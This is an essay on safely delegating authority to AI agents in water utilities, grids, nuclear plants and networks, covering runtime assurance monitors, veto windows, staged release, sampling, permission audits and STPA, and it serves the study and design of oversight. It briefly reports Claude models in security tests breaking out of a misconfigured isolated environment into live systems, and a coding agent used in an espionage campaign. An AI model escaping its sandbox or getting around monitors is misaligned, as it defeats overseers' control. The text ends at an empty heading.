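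A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody can tell whether it is the right command. Sha proposes checking whether a simple, verified controller could still recover after the command, which is easier. The command goes through if recovery would be possible, and otherwise the simple controller takes over. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the complex normal flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that a second controller can handle. That controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

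The limits form a safety envelope, which simple verified software or hardware enforces. Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor were the first to recommend how to certify it. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers a similar approach, using non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

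The approach avoids two problems with testing agents. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guard gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when the main controller changes. A utility could replace its agent's model every three months without restarting its safety case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for AI in physical systems, describes this as separating capability from authority: even a very capable agent keeps its authority only while the safety conditions hold.

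Setting the envelope is more difficult than choosing a limit and stopping there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. With a maximum deceleration *a*, a car at distance *x* from the wall can stop only if its speed *v* satisfies

*v*² ≤ 2*ax*.

At 100 miles per hour and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the brakes must engage about 125 metres before the wall. The guard must act by the last point where recovery is possible, which comes well before anything has gone wrong.

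### One cycle of chlorine dosing

Suppose storms change the river water so quickly that the invented utility wants its agent to set a new chlorine dose every five minutes. An operator would have to approve 288 doses a day, so the utility instead requires chlorine leaving the works to stay between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre. A new dose takes ten minutes to reach the sensors, so their readings never include the effects of the last two doses.

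In one cycle, the following happens:

1. The monitor, a short program that engineers have verified, reads two chlorine sensors. Both show 1.2. If they differed by more than 0.1, the backup controller would take over.
2. The agent proposes a dose. If nothing arrived within 20 seconds, the backup would set the dose.
3. The monitor predicts the highest level that could result if the backup took over right after this dose. It adds the current 1.2, the 0.4 still to come from the last two doses and the 0.5 that the new dose would add, which makes 2.1. It predicts the lowest level in the same way.
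4. Because 2.1 is above the limit, the monitor rejects the dose. The backup, a fixed formula based on water flow and measured chlorine, now runs the pump.
5. The backup keeps control until the readings have stayed within range for 30 minutes. Then the agent may propose doses again.

A monitor that compared only the current reading with the limit would have accepted the dose, since 1.2 is far below 2.0. The 30-minute wait prevents the agent and the backup from swapping control every five minutes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a similar rule, which returns control to the main controller only once the system is safe and stable.

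The utility also keeps its separate trip for high chlorine. If the monitor and backup together just meet safety integrity level 2, with one dangerous failure in a million hours, an overdose would get past them about once in 114 years, even if the agent proposed one in every cycle. The trip would miss one in 100 of these overdoses, so one would reach customers about once in 11,400 years. The utility accepts one in 5,000 years.

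This calculation doesn't include the agent's error rate. The utility can spend its effort proving that a short program works, instead of putting the agent through 1,560 trials without an error.

The result depends on the monitor and the trip failing independently. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of agents for mission-critical engineering, cites nuclear experience showing that identical copies of control software share the same faults. The established defence is to use different designs, so the utility's trip should have its own sensor and share no software with the monitor.

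### Where envelopes fail

Someone has to know the safe region beforehand. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo notes that chemical processes often have no precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers must design the switching rule anew for each use. The method is even harder to apply to computer networks. A backup controller can take over while a chlorine level is still moving towards its limit, but it has no such chance once a command to delete a database runs. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore proposes a gate that assesses an agent's infrastructure changes before they run, but describes the assessment as only probabilistic.

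Even a well-chosen envelope can fail if its measurements are wrong. If the same deposit makes both of the utility's chlorine sensors read 0.6 too low, their readings will match, and the monitor will allow a true level of 2.6. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor readings were wrong on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

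MCAS also shows that a series of permitted actions can do harm. The software limited each push, but it could push again after the pilots had corrected the first one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists sequences of individually plausible decisions among the causes of system failures. Separate devices can also produce such a sequence. During the North American blackout of August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected an overloaded line as if it had a short circuit. Power shifted to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn, and about 50 million people lost electricity.

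*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing guards for vehicles mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and don't check whether a command leaves enough of the budget to finish the journey. Similarly, the utility's agent could keep chlorine just below 2.0 for weeks without breaking a limit. If this doubled chlorine use, the month's reserve would run out in 15 days. The monitor therefore also needs a limit on total use.

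Frequent fallback can remove the benefit of the advanced controller. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synergistic Simplex* by making a learning system miss an obstacle in simulated driving. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without a guard and never hit it with a guard. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the unguarded car completed its route every time, but the car with an older guard completed only one run in ten because the guard kept stopping it.

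Bansal and colleagues raised this to seven in ten by letting the guard use the learning system's estimate of lane positions. They prove that the change preserves the original guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move and sensors don't fail. Ten runs per design are also too few to measure the difference precisely.

A gentler guard adjusts a command instead of replacing it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard on a modified F-16. It mixes the pilot's command with a recovery manoeuvre, whose share grows from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the guard kept the aircraft within its limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was human, so the flights did not test an AI controller. At the utility, such a guard could reduce the rejected dose to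 one that adds only 0.4, leaving the agent in control.

### How long a veto window has to be

A different compromise is to give an operator a set time to veto an action. That time should depend on how quickly people can understand a situation and intervene. Most measurements of this come from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

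*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a pooled analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers take over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are holding a device or looking at something else. Take-over times also varied more when the average was longer. A system that allowed only the average time would therefore give many people too little time to respond, especially those busy with other work.

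Designers can badly misjudge how quickly people will respond. When Boeing developed MCAS, it assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

These times cover taking hold of the controls, but a control-room operator has to judge whether a plan is wrong, which usually takes longer. Nuclear designers in several countries follow a rule that a plant must stay safe for 30 minutes after a fault without any operator action. Swain and Guttmann's estimates support allowing that long, since a team's chance of missing a diagnosis falls from 1 in 10 after 10 minutes to 1 in 1,000 after 30.

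Interpolating between those estimates gives a failure rate of about 3% for the utility's 15-minute window on pump schedules. The true rate is probably higher, because Swain and Guttmann assumed that alarms had alerted the team, whereas a bad pump schedule looks like a good one. Operators would also have less time if several announcements came at once. If 20 arrive in an hour, an operator has an average of three minutes for each, however long the window is.

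The utility should plant faulty schedules and record how long its operators take to object. If 95% object within 25 minutes, the veto window should be at least 25 minutes long. The window must also end before waiting causes harm. If it can't meet both requirements, the veto gives no real protection, and the action needs an envelope.

When there is plenty of time, the utility could simply require approval, so a veto window is useful only if waiting for an answer could be worse than acting without one. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is harmful, *W* the loss if the agent carries out a harmful action and *D* the loss if nobody carries out a sound one. When no one responds, acting is better if

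*pW* < (1 − *p*)*D*.

Suppose 1% of an agent's pump schedules are harmful and each harmful one costs $200,000, so the expected loss from running a schedule without review is $2,000. If waiting until morning to move a pump start adds only $50 to the electricity bill, the agent should wait when no reviewer responds. If a reservoir will run dry in an hour and the loss would be $500,000, the agent should go ahead without a response. The utility can set this default separately for each kind of action, as long as a fixed program, not the agent, decides which kind applies.

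### From advice to control in Google's data centres

From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for the fans, pumps and chillers that cool Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. In 2018, Google let the system apply the settings itself at several data centres.

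*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the best remaining ones against limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked the instructions against separate limits. Operators could switch from AI control to fixed rules at any time, and the system switched to a neutral state if it broke a safety limit.

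Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30% better nine months later. The 40% figure from the advisory period may use a different measure, so these figures don't show that direct control saved less. But Gamble and Gao write that they gave up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen as the technology matured.

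The change was meant to reduce workload more than to increase speed. Operators had told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. A cooling system usually changes slowly enough for a person to step in, so it is a less demanding test than a power grid.

The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how such systems perform today because they are eight years old and come from the company that built the system, without a count of failures or fallbacks. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites in a later trial by DeepMind, the Google laboratory behind the system. All these systems could change only certain settings on cooling equipment, so we can infer little from their record about an agent that can write its own commands.

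### Defending networks against automated attacks

The argument from speed is most common in computer security. The security company CrowdStrike reported in its *2025 Global Threat Report* that criminals who broke into one machine in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to reach another. The fastest took 51 seconds. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which its own coding agent had done 80 to 90% of the attackers' work, at times making several requests a second. If defenders wait for approval, attackers could take over the network before anyone reads the alert.

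In a NATO research group's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) argued that military networks will need agents that hunt hostile software on their own, since people may be too slow or out of contact. Those agents might have to delete or quarantine programs without human approval.

The joint guidance on agents is more cautious. It requires a person's approval for actions including system resets and outbound network traffic, both of which a defending agent might need to control. Sharma and Pursiainen agree that AI can help detect and respond to attacks better, but warn that it also gives attackers more to manipulate. For cyber warfare, they want people to set the goals, limits and rules of engagement in advance.

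Defensive software with broad authority can also cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers, which installed it automatically. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved in that outage, but an attacker who knows that an agent disconnects suspicious machines could fake an attack from an essential machine to get it disconnected.

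The average attack time of 48 minutes is long enough for a person to review many decisions, so it does not support the broadest version of the claim. The fastest attacks leave no time for review, but even then the urgent step is usually to stop the attack from spreading, which requires far less authority than investigating it, deleting software or rebuilding a server.

The two sides are closer on this narrower measure. Kott and colleagues would allow destructive actions only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where the agent runs. The joint guidance also leaves room for small steps that are easy to undo.

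At a water utility, an agent that detects a suspicious login at 3 a.m. could disconnect an office laptop for 30 minutes without asking. A fixed program would allow no more than five disconnections at a time and none in the control room. With those limits, an attacker who fakes the alerts could keep five people from working for half an hour. If the agent could also disconnect the control-room screens, the same fake alerts would leave the operators unable to see the chlorine level.

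## Checking the boundary before and after deployment

A limit of five disconnected laptops protects the control room only if the limit works and the agent has no other way to switch off the operators' screens. Someone has to check both conditions before the agent starts and again whenever something changes. To leave any output unreviewed, an organisation needs evidence that the agent is good enough at the task and that the output still has no path to a critical function. It needs both because a scheduling agent that makes no mistakes could still hold a password that opens the dosing controller, and isolating an agent doesn't stop it from sending technicians to the wrong machine every day.

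The invented utility's maintenance agent drafts about 100 work orders a week, and the planner approves each one. Of these, 75 concern equipment that no critical function is supposed to need, such as office ventilation. The utility would like to issue those 75 without review. The planner's check costs $6 per order and catches 60% of costly errors, which cost $500 each. By the cost rule, the check stops being worthwhile once fewer than 2% of the orders contain a costly error.

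### Five stages of release

Software companies often introduce a new program gradually. Krentsel and colleagues recommend replaying recorded cases, then copying live traffic to the program without letting it affect anyone, then releasing it to a small group of users, and finally to the rest in steps, with a tested way to go back. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who also advise a gradual start for agents, add that organisations should cut an agent's access and autonomy again after failures. The utility could use five stages:

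| Stage | Starts when | Moves on when | Stops or goes back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Engineers have removed everything that nobody knew at the time | At most one costly error in 300 orders | Two costly errors in 300 |
| Shadow mode | The agent reads a copy of live data and cannot issue orders | At most one costly error in 300 new orders, including a week with a major breakdown | Two costly errors, or a draft reaches a technician |
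| Proposals only | Tests of the agent's account find no way around the planner | The same error limit on 300 more orders, and the planner stops 40 of 50 planted errors | An order would have disturbed a critical machine |
| Action after 24 hours unless vetoed | The planner has recalled a test order within an hour | Four weeks without an order for unlisted equipment | A day's announcements go unread |
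| Unreviewed action | The chief engineer signs for a named model version and equipment list | Final stage | Two costly errors in the last 300 sampled orders, or any effect on a critical machine |

The limit of one error follows from the 2% threshold. With one costly error in 300 orders, the utility can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.6%. With two, the bound rises to 2.1%, which is too high.

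Replay is quick and inexpensive, but old records can mislead. A repair report from June may show which bearing was about to fail in May, so the agent must see only what the planner could see in May. The planner's recorded decisions were also sometimes wrong. And if the agent would have postponed an overhaul that the planner ordered, nobody can know whether the pump would have survived the wait.

In shadow mode, the agent works on current data and an engineer compares its drafts with what happens. The planner shouldn't see the drafts, because seeing them would influence the decisions the engineer compares them with. Shadow mode can't show the consequences of the agent's own choices. If the agent keeps postponing work on a fan but the planner keeps ordering that work, the agent never has to deal with a neglected fan.

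An agent that fails a stage should be retested on new cases. If engineers keep adjusting the prompt and retesting on the same 300 orders, they will eventually have a prompt that suits those orders but not necessarily others. Krentsel and colleagues therefore advise keeping the final test cases away from the people and agents who develop the program.

### A staged release in Utah

Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic reduces doctors' review of a medical AI agent in stages. The agent, which Doctronic launched in the state in January 2026, handles requests to renew prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial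 Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, which exclude new prescriptions and controlled substances. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5 to 10% each month. The state can end the agreement at any time.

The plan goes directly from approval in advance to review afterwards, when a patient may already have taken the drug. It names measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks, so it is unclear which result would keep the system in phase one.

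Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure probably overstates the system's accuracy, because the second doctor checked only renewals the first had questioned, not those the first had approved. Doctors considered 31% of the system's referrals on clinical grounds overly cautious.

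Doctronic's own physicians did this checking, and the state has since started an independent review. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. The slides also list one drug as removed from the programme, a small example of narrowing an agent's authority after review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after the launch, states that the regulator had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but that outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities.

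*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that eleven members of the licensing board asked the state in March to halt the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that such agreements are controlled tests and that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for phase one, which was still running seven months after the launch, but it doesn't cover the fully automated refills that the company told Perrone it expected to begin soon.

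The amount of checking in phase two is also unclear. The agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. Finding no errors in 1,000 reviews would put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the error rate, compared with about 3% for 100 reviews.

Even so, Utah has published more than most developers. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety evaluation for 25 of them, and 23 had no third-party testing. Some developers may have tested their agents without publishing the results, but customers can't use those results.

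### Sampling what nobody reviews

Once the planner stops approving the 75 orders, the utility finds errors only if someone looks for them. An engineer can pick orders at random and check each one against the machine's records, at about $20 an order. If 300 of these orders contain no costly error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of costly errors, with 95% confidence.

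This assumes that the engineer recognises every error. If the engineer catches only 60%, the bound is about 1.7%. The engineer also has to choose the orders at random. An engineer who reviews only the first ten each Monday will never see what the agent does on a Friday afternoon when the data feed is late.

At ten orders a week, 300 checks take 30 weeks, so the sample is slow to reveal a change. If the agent misreads a new bulletin and its error rate jumps to 10%, the next ten checks have a 65% chance of including an error. If the rate rises to only 2%, that chance is 18%, and the engineer needs more than five weeks on average to find an error. The utility should check more orders for a while after any change.

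Random samples are likely to miss rare disasters. Suppose one order in 5,000 tells a technician to switch off an electrical panel that also feeds the chlorine analyser. A sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of containing such an order. But the engineer knows what makes an order dangerous and can look for it directly. If 50 of the year's 3,900 orders involve switching off electricity, checking all 50 costs $1,000, while a random sample of 300 would include about four of them. The engineer should check these orders before the work starts, which in effect means a small group of orders goes back to review. The results should be counted separately, because the riskiest orders are a poor guide to the ordinary ones.

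To find orders that the agent failed to write, the engineer has to sample machines, because a sample of orders can't include the missing ones. The engineer picks 20 machines from the equipment list, inspects their records and decides whether each should have had an order this month.

### Testing whether a path exists

Sampling is even less useful for finding paths. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models took security tests. In three runs, the models reached the internet through a partner's misconfigured environment and got into the live systems of three organisations, although they had been told they had no internet access. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of the three. Trying to open an outside website from that environment would probably have exposed the fault at once. Krentsel and colleagues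 conclude that testers should treat isolation as an assumption and verify it before the test begins.

A good first step is to audit permissions by comparing everything the agent's account may do with what it has done. Suppose the maintenance agent has 46 permissions and used nine in the past three months. An engineer might keep those nine and four more that the agent needs for the annual inspection, and remove the other 33. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly auditing changes in privileges and comparing the register of approved agents with the agents actually running. This comparison can reveal an agent from a forgotten trial that still has its password. They also advise denying agents write access to logs, since an agent that can edit the log could make the audit worthless.

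The nine permissions in use may still allow more than their names suggest, as did the key used to delete PocketOS's database. An engineer with written authorisation should sign in as the agent and try the actions it must not be able to take: approving its own order, altering a reading in the historian and opening the dosing controller's settings. Even a harmless-looking network scan can crash an old industrial controller, so the engineer should try the riskier actions on a test copy and confirm that the live system has the same settings.

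Account tests don't find paths that rely on people passing information between systems. To find these, the utility can put a harmless, unusual phrase in the agent's working notes and search its other systems for the phrase a month later. If it turns up in the control room's shift log, someone has been copying the notes there.

### Looking for unsafe actions with STPA

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. Investigators concluded that NASA most likely lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software mistook a jolt for a touchdown. Sensors in the legs registered the jolt when the legs unfolded, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Checking only for broken sensors would not have revealed this problem.

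Analysts can look for accidents of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Second, they diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Third, they work out when each control action, or its absence, would be unsafe. Fourth, they look for the circumstances that could produce the unsafe action and set constraints to prevent it.

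An action can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Example from the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No order for a standby pump with a failing bearing |
| Given when it causes a hazard | An order to service an office fan requires switching off a panel that also feeds the chlorine analyser |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The standby pump's overhaul begins before the main pump is back in service |
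| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A valve stays shut after the repair is finished |

The office fan is the most instructive case because it was on the list of equipment that no critical function needs. The agent read the list correctly, the fan did need servicing, and the technician followed the order, but the list didn't show what else was on the same panel. The utility can add a constraint by having a fixed program hold any order that involves switching off a panel, unless an electrician has confirmed that the panel feeds nothing critical.

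A graph of paths would contain this route only if someone had thought to draw an arrow from the fan to the panel. STPA makes that more likely, because the team has to ask what could make each order dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA for agents because security problems often come from interactions between components. They also recommend a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents.

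But STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show that overdoses will happen less than once in 5,000 years. Its results also depend on who does the analysis, since a team of software engineers may never learn where the panel's cables go.

### When earlier evidence expires

All this evidence describes a particular agent in a particular setting. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping a dated record that links the claim of safety to its evidence, assumptions, permitted scope and owners, along with the conditions that would invalidate it. For the maintenance agent, the last part of that record might look like this:

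| Change | Evidence it voids | What the utility repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates and the planner's measured hit rate | Replay, then 300 new orders as proposals, with planted errors |
| New prompt | Error rates | Replay, then shadow mode if the results differ |
| New tool | Absence of paths; error rates for work that uses the tool | Permission audit, account tests and STPA, then the stages |
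| New data source | Error rates; protection against hidden instructions | Replay with corrupted and hostile data, then shadow mode |
| New use of the output | Absence of paths; the estimated loss from an error | Regrade the task and redraw the graph |

Some earlier evidence still holds when a new model replaces the old one. Like the dosing monitor, a fixed program that blocks orders for a dosing pump needs no new proof, but evidence that the old agent never tried to get around the program is much weaker for the new agent. Arora and colleagues would also retest the conditions under which the agent must call a person.

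Suppliers can replace a model without changing the product's name, so the contract should lock the model version and require notice of any update. To detect changes, the utility can also run the same 50 test cases every night and investigate if the results shift. The five stages take at least three months, so if the utility accepted every new model immediately, its agent might never reach the final stage.

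The surroundings can change too. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that works until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. At the utility, an electrician might connect a new chlorine analyser to an office panel, which would make a previously harmless order dangerous.

### Drift by habit

The hardest change to detect is a change in how people use the agent's output, because the model, prompt and permissions stay the same. The utility allows the agent's trend charts to go unreviewed because only the planner sees them, for information. Then the planner shows a chart to a supervisor, who asks for a copy each week. By autumn, the supervisor has stopped sending technicians to check pumps whose charts look normal, so whether a pump is inspected now depends on a chart that no one has reviewed.

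Nobody made an obvious mistake, since the charts had been accurate for months and the technicians had other work. But the evidence for leaving the charts unreviewed no longer applied once the supervisor cancelled the first inspection. The utility can watch for this by counting the routine inspections that staff skip and asking them what they would do without the charts.

It can also remove the charts for a week, at a quiet time and with technicians available, and see which work stops. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how Google used this method on Chubby, an internal service that failed so rarely that other teams began to build services that couldn't run without it. Google then switched Chubby off from time to time so that those teams would discover their dependence in a planned outage.

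### Returning an agent to review

The utility should decide in advance what will take the agent's authority away, because a manager who has grown used to the savings will be tempted to treat each warning as an exception. Its list for the maintenance agent could be:

- an order affects a critical machine, or the fixed program blocks an attempt to issue one;
- the last 300 sampled orders contain two costly errors;
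- the model, prompt, tools, data or use of the output change without approval;
- the weekly sample or the log stops;
- a flood, drought or major breakdown takes the plant outside the conditions in which engineers tested the agent.

Some of these conditions can occur before any harm does. If the log stops, the agent may still be working correctly, but the utility can no longer confirm it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. At the utility, a short program can switch the account from issuing orders to drafting them, without waiting for Monday's meeting.

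If the agent loses its authority, someone must review the orders. Reviewing 75 orders a week at six minutes each takes seven and a half hours, and the planner may by then have other duties and be out of practice. The utility should rehearse the switch to human review for a week twice a year. Before restoring the agent's authority, engineers should preserve the records of what happened, find and correct the cause, and repeat the affected stages.

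### Whether checking costs more than it saves

At this utility, all this checking can easily cost more than the planner's approvals did. Leaving 3,900 orders a year unreviewed saves $23,400. For each new model, an engineer must check 300 orders at $20 each, which costs $6,000. With four new models a year, these checks cost $24,000, which is more than the utility saves, even before it pays for the weekly samples.

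If the utility changes models only once a year, it spends $6,000 on revalidation and $9,600 on ten checks a week in the other 48 weeks, which leaves $7,800. The utility could therefore keep the same model for a year, as long as the supplier still supports it and fixes its security flaws. The initial release, permission audits and account tests would take part of the $7,800.

Having more plants helps more than waiting longer. The company with forty plants would save $936,000 a year on the same kind of orders, and four shared revalidations would still cost $24,000. But 300 orders spread over forty plants include only seven or eight from each, too few to detect a problem that affects one plant. Each plant would also need its own path tests because the cables and permissions differ.

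Krentsel and colleagues argue that effort spent on assurance should increase with risk, and that organisations should measure productivity over the whole workflow, including the checks. If an agent doesn't improve that workflow, they would reduce its autonomy. They give no cost figures, and Utah's regulator had no robust evidence of benefits when it published its update, so it is hard to tell how often the benefits of delegation outweigh the effort of checking.

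The finance director's calculation is therefore a good reason for a small utility to keep the planner's approval, but not to drop the checks and leave the orders unreviewed, because the $23,400 would then depend on an error rate nobody had measured since the last model change.

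## What sectors delegate to agents and what they reserve for people

The invented utility keeps its planner's approval because checking the agent would cost more than it saves. Companies that run real grids, reactors, aircraft, hospitals and networks mostly keep a person's approval too, but usually because a licence, a law or a long-standing procedure specifies who has to decide. Most of these rules are older than AI agents. Agents work without review mainly where no such rule applies, for example when they search documents or ask for a missing form.

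It is harder to establish what agents do in practice than what the rules allow, because most accounts come from companies that sell or buy the agents. Many of the examples are pilots, or designs that researchers have tried only in a simulator.

### Electricity

The clearest case of real use is in planning. Before a power station connects to the grid, engineers simulate its effect on lines and transformers in an interconnection study. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services to prepare the data and run parts of the workflow. By Amazon's account, data preparation that used to take about two weeks now takes hours. Conventional simulation software still runs the physics calculations, and Duke's engineers make all final engineering decisions.

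Amazon does not give an error rate in its announcement or say how closely anyone checks the prepared data. If an agent enters the wrong capacity for a transformer, the simulation will misrepresent the grid even though the software runs correctly, and the engineer who makes the final decision may never see the mistake.

The examples closer to real-time operation are pilots. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, is testing language models on requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan expect faster verification of these requests if the prototype meets its targets. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the supplier OATI built a separate agent for each task, such as extracting keywords. It tests each agent alone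 and plans to run them in parallel before adding them to the outage system step by step. This caution makes sense even though the agents only help to process requests, because one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage, as OATI points out in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*.

In two German pilots, a planning agent has more authority than a control-room agent. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* describes a distribution company whose planning agent reads scanned site plans, requests missing documents by itself and writes details into the planning data. Staff check the results. The control-room agent, from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, has read-only access. Haufe concludes that a company should set limits for each step of the work, not for each department.

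In North America, grid control rooms must fill real-time posts with certified operators under PER-003, a binding standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC defines an operator as an individual, so an agent can't hold the post. But the standard doesn't require the operator to approve every action. For example, automatic generation control has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds for decades.

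NERC's security standards for critical infrastructure are even less specific. According to a post on the industry site Energy Central, companies and regulators drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important, and they neither allow nor forbid it. The standards mainly cover computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. That would include an agent that can open circuit breakers but probably not one that plans next month's maintenance, although a missed overhaul can also cause an outage. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim as saying that the operating environment is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development".

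More ambitious uses are still at the research stage. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a US national laboratory's plans to test tools for operators facing storms, wildfires and attacks. The Department of Energy's July 2026 awards include funding for the Electric Power Research Institute's "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. These awards fund development but don't authorize connecting the resulting tools to a grid.

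### Nuclear power

US nuclear regulations allow only licensed operators to work a reactor's controls, defined as devices that directly affect its reactivity or power level. Anyone who works another device that may affect reactivity or power level needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. These requirements are close to the rule on unreviewed output, with a stricter condition for direct effects than for possible ones. But they cover equipment, not advice, so they do not apply to an agent that summarises a procedure for the operator.

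Nuclear regulators have so far published more frameworks than rules for AI in reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan includes a scale of autonomy that runs from machine insight for a human decision to machine decisions without human intervention. In 2024, the Commission and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint considerations for developers, in which the care needed depends on the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy. Neither document permits an agent to control a reactor.

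Nuclear plants use language models mainly for office work. At Diablo Canyon in California, the operator PG&E introduced a tool from the company Atomic Canyon that searches the plant's technical documents. Staff then read the documents themselves, which gives some protection against a wrong summary but none if the search misses the relevant page.

A research design from Tsinghua University would bring agents into the control room. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe a system that watches both the reactor and the operator:

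1. A neural network reads 33 plant measurements and identifies what has gone wrong.
2. An agent matches the written procedure to the screens and buttons that the operator will need.
3. A simulated operator estimates how long the steps will take, and a language model estimates the chance of a mistake under current conditions.
4. A safety gate combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the system may only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator has to approve them.

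The time estimate shows how such a gate can put a number on workload. Xiao and colleagues assume that the time required follows a lognormal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.28. If *m* is the median time required, *a* the time available and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of running out of time is

1 − Φ(ln(*a*/*m*) / 0.28).

An operator who needs a median of 10 minutes runs out of time in about 7% of cases when 15 minutes are available, and in 0.7% when 20 are.

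But the gate requires the operator's approval when it detects that the operator is overloaded, which is when that approval is least reliable. Calling a second operator would be safer. Speed is also a limit, because the language model can take up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation.

The experiment is also a poor guide to real plants because graduate students, not licensed operators, worked through a shutdown procedure on a simulator. The paper gives their number as three in one place and six in another. Six may be right, since three sessions of 20 to 40 minutes would total at most two hours, and the paper reports three hours of data. Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times and workloads matched the measured ones, but they do not say how many unsafe suggestions the gate stopped.

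### Aviation

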